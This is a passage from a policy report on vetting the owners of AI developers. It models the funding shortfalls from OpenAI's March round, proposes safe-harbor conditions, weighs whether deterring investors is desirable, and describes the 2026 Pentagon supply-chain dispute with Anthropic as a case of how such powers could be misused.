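Index funds matter once a developer lists its shares. The biggest managers commonly hold more than 5 percent of large American companies, so a low threshold with no exemption would soon require them to seek approval. They have to follow the index and can't choose another company instead, so they would either apply or hold fewer shares than the index requires and track it less accurately. Index funds mostly buy from other shareholders, so if they bought less, the developer would not lose cash directly, but it would get a lower price for any new shares it sold.

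Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* predicts that most institutions will spread their money across all the big AI companies, much as an index fund does. A pension fund that invests this way would own a fraction of a percent of each developer and would not have to file anything. It would reconsider investing only if it wanted a stake large enough to carry duties after approval, such as promising to support the company if it got into trouble. Pension trustees could rarely make that promise.

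Individuals would not be vetted, though a bank that pools their money in one vehicle might be if it votes the shares. 杨 reports that OpenAI is working with investment banks to raise more from wealthy and ordinary individuals. They could therefore replace some of the lost money. But individuals supplied just over $3 billion in March, and would have had to invest another ten times that amount to replace SoftBank.

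### Money from other sources

A public share sale is the only substitute that has matched the largest private investors. Anthropic's listing raised $81 billion, not counting the extra shares, and SpaceX's raised $75 billion. The next largest, by the chipmaker SK Hynix in July 2026 and the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2019, each raised about $26 billion, roughly a third as much, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The two AI developers listed within six months of each other, and almost none of their buyers would have needed approval.

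SpaceX's listing also shows that a vetting law need hardly affect the people who supply the money. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Class B shares carry ten votes each and elect a majority of the board, which leaves Elon Musk in control. An authority that vetted existing owners would have had to examine Musk but could have ignored nearly everyone who bought shares in June. If it had found Musk unfit, though, the sale might not have happened.

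Companies can't count on being able to list their shares when they need money. OpenAI postponed its listing and later began seeking private money in the autumn, after which investors sold AI shares heavily. A fall in technology shares both makes private investors hesitate and closes the public market, so a listing, the best substitute for a large investor, may be unavailable just when a developer loses one.

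Borrowing would preserve some of the computing power, but Anthropic would have to repay the debt with interest. According to Rijo, Broadcom's notes never pay Anthropic cash, and Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter. If Anthropic used the full $42 billion at once and repaid nothing for three years, it would owe about $55 billion at the normal rate of 9 percent. It would not owe shareholders any such repayment. A law that vetted only owners would not cover lenders, who can gain influence over a borrower that falls behind on its payments.

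Revenue is becoming a serious source of money for the leading developers. Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Mowshowitz. At its third-quarter rate, it would take in about $67 billion a year, which would nearly cover the commitments due in the next twelve months but leave nothing for staff and other costs. OpenAI is further from funding itself from revenue. Its chip and data center commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate.

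Google and Meta can pay for their models out of profits from advertising and other businesses, although even Google has announced plans to raise $80 billion for AI, Axios reports. A parent company that funds its own AI division adds no new owner, so nobody has to file. Vetting would therefore burden independent developers more than those inside large companies. It might weaken OpenAI and Anthropic relative to Google while hardly changing total spending on AI. A developer that ran short of money might then look for a buyer, and the most likely buyers would be the same large technology companies.

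### A $122 billion round under three sets of assumptions

The examples below apply the shortfall formula to the actual sums in OpenAI's March round. The percentages are illustrations, not forecasts, but each set corresponds to a recognizable kind of law.

The light case is a 10 percent threshold, which only SoftBank would have crossed. The middle case is a 5 percent threshold with conditions on borrowed money. In that case, Amazon's investment falls by 15 percent, roughly the reduction it would have needed to stay under the threshold, and SoftBank's falls by 30 percent, the $9 billion cut described above. In the severe case, the authority must also approve supply contracts, and there is no safe harbor. A "deterred" investor may buy a smaller stake or may not invest at all.

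| | Light | Middling | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon ($50 billion), share deterred | 0% | 15% | 60% |
| NVIDIA ($30 billion), share deterred | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| SoftBank ($30 billion), share deterred | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Others ($12 billion), share deterred | 5% | 15% | 30% |
| Total deterred | $3.6 billion | $21.3 billion | $63.6 billion |
| Share replaced | 75% | 50% | 10% |
| Shortfall | $0.9 billion | $10.7 billion | $57.2 billion |
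| Shortfall as a share of the round | 0.7% | 8.7% | 47% |

In the middle case, Amazon accounts for $7.5 billion of the $21.3 billion deterred, NVIDIA for $3 billion, SoftBank for $9 billion and the others for $1.8 billion. To replace half of that, the smaller investors would have had to put in about $10.7 billion more, roughly doubling their investment. That was plausible in March 2026 but would have been much less plausible in November.

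The severe case assumes a lower replacement rate because several large funding gaps would open at once. If losses spread as they did among American start-ups after 2018, when each lost deal was accompanied by the loss of another one and a half, even the middle case would produce a shortfall of about $53 billion. That seems unlikely for a company every investor already knows, but it shows how much the shortfall depends on whether other investors replace the lost money.

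The formula gives a more robust result when solved for the share of the round that vetting would have to deter to cause a given shortfall. Losing a third of this round would leave it about $41 billion short. If other investors replaced half of the deterred money, the law would have to deter two-thirds of the round to cause that shortfall. If they replaced only a tenth, deterring 37 percent would be enough. Amazon alone supplied 41 percent, so a law that drove it away completely could choke a round like this one without deterring any other investor.

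### Conditions for a safe harbor

A safe harbor could prevent much of this loss by exempting investors who can't steer the company. The bank rules, CFIUS and the British Act supply most of the parts:

| Subject | Possible condition for exemption | Nearest model |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Less than 10 percent | American bank rules |
| Total equity | Less than 25 percent, counting convertible notes as shares | American bank rules |
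| Board | No director, observer or right to nominate one | CFIUS |
| Information | Financial reports only, no private technical information | CFIUS |
| Supply contracts | No more than 5 percent of the developer's revenue or expenses | The Federal Reserve's 2020 rule |
| Conversion | Shares gain votes only after a wide public sale, or in lots of 2 percent or less | The thrift regulator's 2008 letter |
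| Joint action | Holdings of investors who agree on votes count together | European and British bank rules |
| Later review | The authority may call in an exempt stake for a limited period | The British Act |

The condition on supply contracts decides how much money the safe harbor saves. These are the likely results for some of the investments in the earlier cases, with and without it:

| Investment | Exempt without the contract limit? | Exempt with it? |
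|---|---|---|
| GIC and MGX in Anthropic | Yes, unless they hold rights nobody has disclosed | Yes, on the same condition |
| FTX in Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon and Google in Anthropic | Yes, after changes to the terms of their shares | No |
| Amazon in OpenAI | Probably | Probably not |
| NVIDIA in OpenAI | Probably | Depends on how the law counts chips bought through others |
| SoftBank in OpenAI | No, if its votes match its equity | No |
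| Microsoft in OpenAI | No, if its votes match its equity | No |
| Spark Capital in Anthropic | No, because of its place on the board | No |

Amazon and Google would need new terms because their Class N shares generally gain votes on resale, which could give one buyer a large block of votes. Limiting the size of each sale would prevent this with little burden on the sellers, now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly. Both companies would also have to give up any access to private technical information, which might be a bigger concern for them.

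FTX's shares had no votes, so a safe harbor based on influence would have exempted it, although it was the one owner whose money turned out to belong to other people. An authority could require every investor with more than 5 percent of the equity to prove where its money came from, even if the investor were otherwise exempt. The investment could go ahead at once, and the authority could check the records afterwards. FTX might have forged its records or withdrawn, but honest investors would lose little time.

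### The price of making it hard to evade

An investor can check in an afternoon whether it is within a limit on votes, equity and board seats. Such limits avoid the uncertainty that seems to have deterred investors in Europe. But they are easy to get around, because a supplier that gives up its votes can get the influence it wants through a contract.

In the severe case above, a safe harbor without the contract limit might cut the share deterred to 10 percent for Amazon and NVIDIA and 5 percent for the smaller investors. If SoftBank's share and the low replacement rate stayed the same, the shortfall would fall from $57.2 billion to $21.2 billion. Adding the contract limit would exclude Amazon and NVIDIA, the investors whose influence is hardest to measure, and the safe harbor would then save only $2.7 billion instead of $36 billion.

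One compromise would treat the shares and the contracts separately. A supplier could buy non-voting shares immediately, and the authority would review the contracts afterwards, with power to change certain terms but not to make the developer return the money. TPG's investment in Washington Mutual followed a similar order. Suppliers would still worry about which terms the authority would change, so it would need to publish a list of acceptable ones in advance.

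The Federal Reserve's 2008 standard would be a poor one to copy. It favored contracts that a bank could end without penalty, and Anthropic's largest computing contracts don't meet that condition. But a cloud company that builds a data center for one customer needs some assurance of payment, so banning minimum payments would make computing power scarcer or more expensive. A more useful law would restrict what a supplier can demand when a developer can't pay. It could forbid the supplier to take votes, board seats or early access to models in exchange for leniency, while still allowing the supplier to charge interest or resell the unused capacity.

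A statute would need to define how to count shares as carefully as it sets the limits, or each investor could choose whichever figure kept it exempt. Lichtenberg reports that Amazon owns 14.6 percent of Anthropic although it chose not to waive its 12 percent cap for the listing. The contract and the prospectus therefore presumably count shares differently. If every note were converted, Amazon would own 23.6 percent, just inside a 25 percent equity limit.

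A strict rule on joint action would have the opposite problem, because it would catch too many people. A safe harbor could treat investors as a group if they promise to vote together, but not if they only sign a round's standard agreement on information and future purchases. The power to call in exempt stakes could then be used for unusual arrangements, though it would bring back some uncertainty, because an investor who meets every condition could still face a review. A deadline of six months after the purchase and a requirement to give reasons would keep that risk small enough that most large investors would probably accept it.

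## Whether deterring some investors is desirable

Losing an investor does not always leave a developer worse off, and even when it does, the public may benefit. People who agree on how much investment a vetting law would deter can therefore still disagree about whether to pass it.

### Deterrence as the purpose

Bank supervisors want buyers with hidden debts or stolen money to give up before filing, so they are content to refuse few applications. The argument for vetting the owners of AI developers in the same way is reconstructed from banking. An owner with influence over a frontier developer could press it to release a model early, share its technology or drop a safety commitment, and most of the harm would fall on people who own no shares. A developer that needs cash can't be relied on to turn such an owner away. Amodei sought Gulf money even though he told staff in 2025 that he was unhappy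 about doing so.

On this view the lost investment is the price of protection, but the economy loses less than the full shortfall because investors will put their money into something else. Suppose vetting leaves a developer $2 billion short. If each dollar would have produced $1.20 of value at the developer and produces $1 elsewhere, the economy loses $400 million. The law would be worth that cost if it cut the chance of a $40 billion disaster by more than one percentage point. Nobody knows the real figures for AI, and Akcigit and co-authors had the same trouble putting a value on lost secrets.

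Opponents can reply that delay and legal fees tend to drive away harmless investors first. A pension fund that could earn almost as much from another company will leave once the process becomes slow or expensive. Somebody who wants influence over a frontier model will put up with far more, because investing in another industry won't provide it. Dishonest investors have more to fear from a question they can't answer truthfully than from delay, especially where a false answer is a crime. So the reply counts more against a long test than against a short, probing one. But a patient foreign state with clean money and good lawyers could answer every question, and Biddle and other critics of Gulf investors worry most about states like that.

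Slower funding might also ease the race between developers, which leaves them little time for safety work. Sanders and Casar want to slow AI directly, by pausing advanced development until a new agency has rules in place. The argument that vetting could help slow AI by reducing funding is this report's reconstruction, and it is weak. If the amount a developer can spend doubles every year, a lasting cut of 8.7 percent, the shortfall in the middle case for OpenAI's March round, would delay the developer by about seven weeks. A cut of 47 percent, the severe case, would delay it by about eleven months.

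Only developers that depend on outside investors would face these delays, while their rivals kept going. A developer short of cash might also cut safety research before products that bring in revenue. An authority that used a fitness test to slow AI down would have to refuse investors who were fit. Anyone who wants AI to slow down would do better to argue for a rule that covers every developer.

### Honest investors, rivals and internal funding

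Vetting would also deter some honest investors, as the European and American screening studies suggest. Supporters can answer that uncertainty probably caused much of the European loss, so a law with clear limits and a well-drafted safe harbor would probably deter fewer of them. It would still deter some, mostly in its first year or two.

Amodei's complaint about competitors that accept Gulf money is a version of the argument about rivals. A law covering every American developer would address it for American competitors but not foreign ones. How much foreign competitors matter depends on whether deterred investors would fund them instead. A sovereign fund might, if it mainly wants a stake somewhere in the industry, but Amazon would be very unlikely to respond to an American review by funding a Chinese developer.

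Less careful domestic developers could gain too, because vetting owners doesn't assess how a company trains or releases its models. Suppose one developer tests its models thoroughly and relies on outside investors, while another tests little and is funded by its wealthy founder. Vetting could reduce the first developer's funding without affecting the second's. The authority could examine the founder, but a reckless founder whose finances are in order would probably pass.

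Google and Meta would have a similar advantage, since they can fund AI from their other profits. (This objection and the one about careless developers are reconstructed from how the companies raise money, not taken from a published critic of vetting.) A legislature could vet whoever controls the parent company. Google and Meta would then face similar scrutiny, but they would not lose funding, because no outside investor would leave. Vetting might also help them if a standalone developer ran short of money and tried to sell itself to one of them. The authority would have to approve the buyer, and might have to choose between letting a very large company grow and letting the developer fail.

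### Protection for founders and existing owners

A vetting law can make a company's present owners harder to remove. This argument is also a reconstruction. An investor who wants to replace a company's managers usually buys a block of shares quietly and then looks for allies among the other shareholders. Under a vetting law, the investor would have to file at the threshold and wait months while the managers prepared a defense. Shareholders who agreed to vote the same way might count as acting in concert and have to file too. Existing owners would avoid all of this if the law exempted them. Takeovers provide some evidence for the argument. Foreign takeovers fell after Congress strengthened CFIUS in 2007, which left managers in sensitive industries with fewer bidders to fear.

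Vetting would change little at the leading developers for now. Founders already control Anthropic and SpaceX, and a nonprofit controls OpenAI. The price alone would stop most challengers, since 5 percent of Anthropic cost $75 billion at its listing. But if a developer worth that much lost nine-tenths of its value, 5 percent would cost $7.5 billion, which many more investors could afford. Such a company might need new owners, and a law that deterred them would protect managers who had failed.

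Some people would welcome that protection, because a challenger might want to scrap a developer's safety commitments. But the founder can also be a danger. The fairest remedy is to test existing owners on the same terms as newcomers and repeat the test every few years. If the authority could suspend an unfit founder's votes, vetting would make founders less entrenched, but it would also give the government considerable power over the people who run the company.

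### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government could use vetting to get something unrelated from a developer, such as by holding up a large investor until the developer changed a policy or stopped criticizing a minister. No vetting law for AI developers exists, but the US Defense Department's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 is a close parallel. The department invoked two supply-chain security laws during a dispute over how it could use Claude.

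The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when the department asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes what followed. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop them. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with the company.

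Hegseth's announcement threatened Anthropic's funding as well as its sales. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the military, so the announcement, taken literally, would have forced each to choose between the Pentagon and a company it partly owned and supplied. The formal designation in March was narrower, barring Anthropic from military procurement as a contractor or subcontractor. Investors still contacted Anthropic with concerns, and the company feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

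Yet Anthropic raised $65 billion in May, and in November it sold about $119.5 billion of shares while one of the two designations was still in force. Investors will apparently tolerate a government's hostility to a company if they want its shares enough. This is only weak evidence about vetting, because the designation restricted Anthropic's customers, whereas a vetting authority could block investments.

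The government had a serious case, because commanders need to know before an operation that their software will do what they ask. Judge Gregory Katsas pointed out in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit appeals court ruling that upheld one designation, that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had stopped it from performing tasks for government users more than once. The two sides had also argued over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation then under way overseas. Thayer (2026) made a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military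 uses.

Anthropic's lawyer answered that the department could decline to buy Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Lin agreed that the department could choose its suppliers but found no good reason for it to go further. Once the military has installed a Claude model, Anthropic can't change it, switch it off or see how the military uses it, and the government stopped claiming otherwise. One set of refusals came from the ordinary commercial version, which a public health agency had been using. The department had also given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, with both disputed restrictions in place. On March 4, a day after the formal designation, a senior official wrote to Amodei about a possible deal, saying "we are very close here."

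Anthropic had to challenge the two laws in separate courts, which reached opposite results:

| | California court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 law on sensitive military systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose sabotage or interference counts | That of "an adversary" | That of "any person" |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for public criticism | The government acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
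| Fair procedure | Anthropic should have had notice and a hearing first | Prompt notice and a chance to respond afterwards were enough |
| Outcome | For Anthropic on nearly every claim | For the government, by two votes to one |

The appeals judges disagreed about whether the 2018 law requires a hostile motive. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilful control for any reason. Under that reading, a company can be a supply-chain risk because of a restriction it states openly in its contract. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at deliberate and deceptive subversion.

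Before the appeals court ruled, the government argued that the California decision did not settle the second case because the designations were separate actions, as MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the government in three major cases since 2018.

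A vetting law would carry this danger whichever court is right. If the D.C. Circuit is right, officials may lawfully use a security law to settle an open disagreement over contract terms. If the California court is right, officials broke the law to punish a critic, and the company waited almost six months for a judgment, although a temporary order protected it from late March.

### Vetting as a bargaining tool

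Vetting would have given officials a quieter way to pressure Anthropic. The company raised $30 billion in February 2026, the month of Hegseth's ultimatum. If a law had required officials to approve the lead investors, they could have kept asking those investors for documents until Anthropic gave way, without announcing anything that a court could review.

The government can already pressure AI developers in other ways, so vetting would add to an existing problem. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*, mentions that the Commerce Department had imposed export controls on Anthropic and lifted them around the start of July. Deutscher also describes Nippon Steel's takeover of U.S. Steel, a closer precedent for ownership vetting. To win approval for the deal, U.S. Steel gave the government a "golden share", which lets it veto plant closures and some other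 business decisions. The government used its power over a change of owner to gain lasting control over parts of the company. Supporters of the arrangement could reply that the buyer accepted the terms and that the veto protects jobs. But an AI developer in the same position might have to offer a veto over where it builds data centers or whom it serves.

A government that owned shares in developers would have a further conflict of interest. OpenAI executives reportedly suggested giving the US government 5 percent of the company, worth $42.6 billion at the March valuation, and *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher 2026) reports that Trump confirmed talks on such stakes. A vetting authority that answered to the government might approve a questionable investor who raised the value of the government's shares, or delay one who wanted to fund a competitor.

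### Safeguards against misuse

Published criteria protect investors only if they are narrow. Both supply-chain laws publish their definitions of the risk, but judges still disagreed about whether the 2018 definition could cover an honest company. A vetting law could also list what the authority may not consider, such as a developer's public statements, its contracts with the government and its rules on how customers use its models. However, precise criteria help hostile investors arrange their affairs to pass. Bank supervisors accept some of that risk when they publish guidance, and giving the authority power to examine arrangements designed to avoid the rules would reduce it.

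Deadlines matter more in vetting than in most regulation, because an authority can block an investor by doing nothing. A deadline does not always prevent this, since many authorities can delay or pause it by asking for more information. A law for AI developers could allow one pause of fixed length and then treat a failure to reply as approval. That would protect a funding round without a lawsuit. An overworked authority might respond by refusing difficult applications to be safe, so the law should also require it to explain each refusal.

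An official completed the Pentagon's four-page memo of reasons only after Hegseth had announced the designation, and Anthropic learned the factual basis during its lawsuit. The memo was still useful, because it complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", which Lin treated as evidence of retaliation. The record did not show which milder measures the department had considered. The law could require a vetting authority to explain, before a refusal takes effect, why a smaller stake or a limit on information would not be enough. A careful official could still write better reasons and hide the real ones, but it is harder to invent a plausible concern about an investor's finances when the investor can answer it.

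The investor should therefore see the evidence before the decision. The California court relied partly on *Ralls*, a 2014 case in which the D.C. Circuit held that a company facing a CFIUS order was entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. The 2018 supply-chain law also requires notice, but lets officials postpone it when they see an urgent threat to national security. Vetting a new purchase needs no such exception, since the investor gets no shares until the authority approves. An authority reviewing an existing owner might need one, and could briefly suspend the owner's voting rights while it heard the case.

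Court review is too slow to save most funding rounds. The D.C. Circuit took more than six months to decide Anthropic's case, even on an expedited schedule. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court refused to suspend the designation in the meantime, partly because it saw only a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". A developer spending $1 billion a month would have to find more than $6 billion elsewhere during a case that long.

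Many refused investors would never sue the government. Amazon sells a lot to it, and a sovereign fund usually wants good relations with it. Developers should therefore have their own right to challenge a refusal. Judges are also likely to look more closely at a finding that an investor hid its debts than at a judgment about national security. A law that vets investors on their honesty and finances would therefore give judges more to check than the supply-chain laws did.

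An independent authority would have less reason to trade an approval for something else. It should sit outside the departments that buy AI and have no part in managing any government shares in developers. The Federal Reserve, which vets the owners of banks, is an obvious model. But a president may appoint sympathetic people to run the authority, and its staff may come to favor the few companies they deal with every day. It would also know less than the intelligence agencies about foreign investors, so CFIUS could keep judging foreign threats while the new authority judged only investors' fitness. Some foreign investors would then have to file twice, but a shared questionnaire and deadlines that run at the same time could keep the extra delay small.
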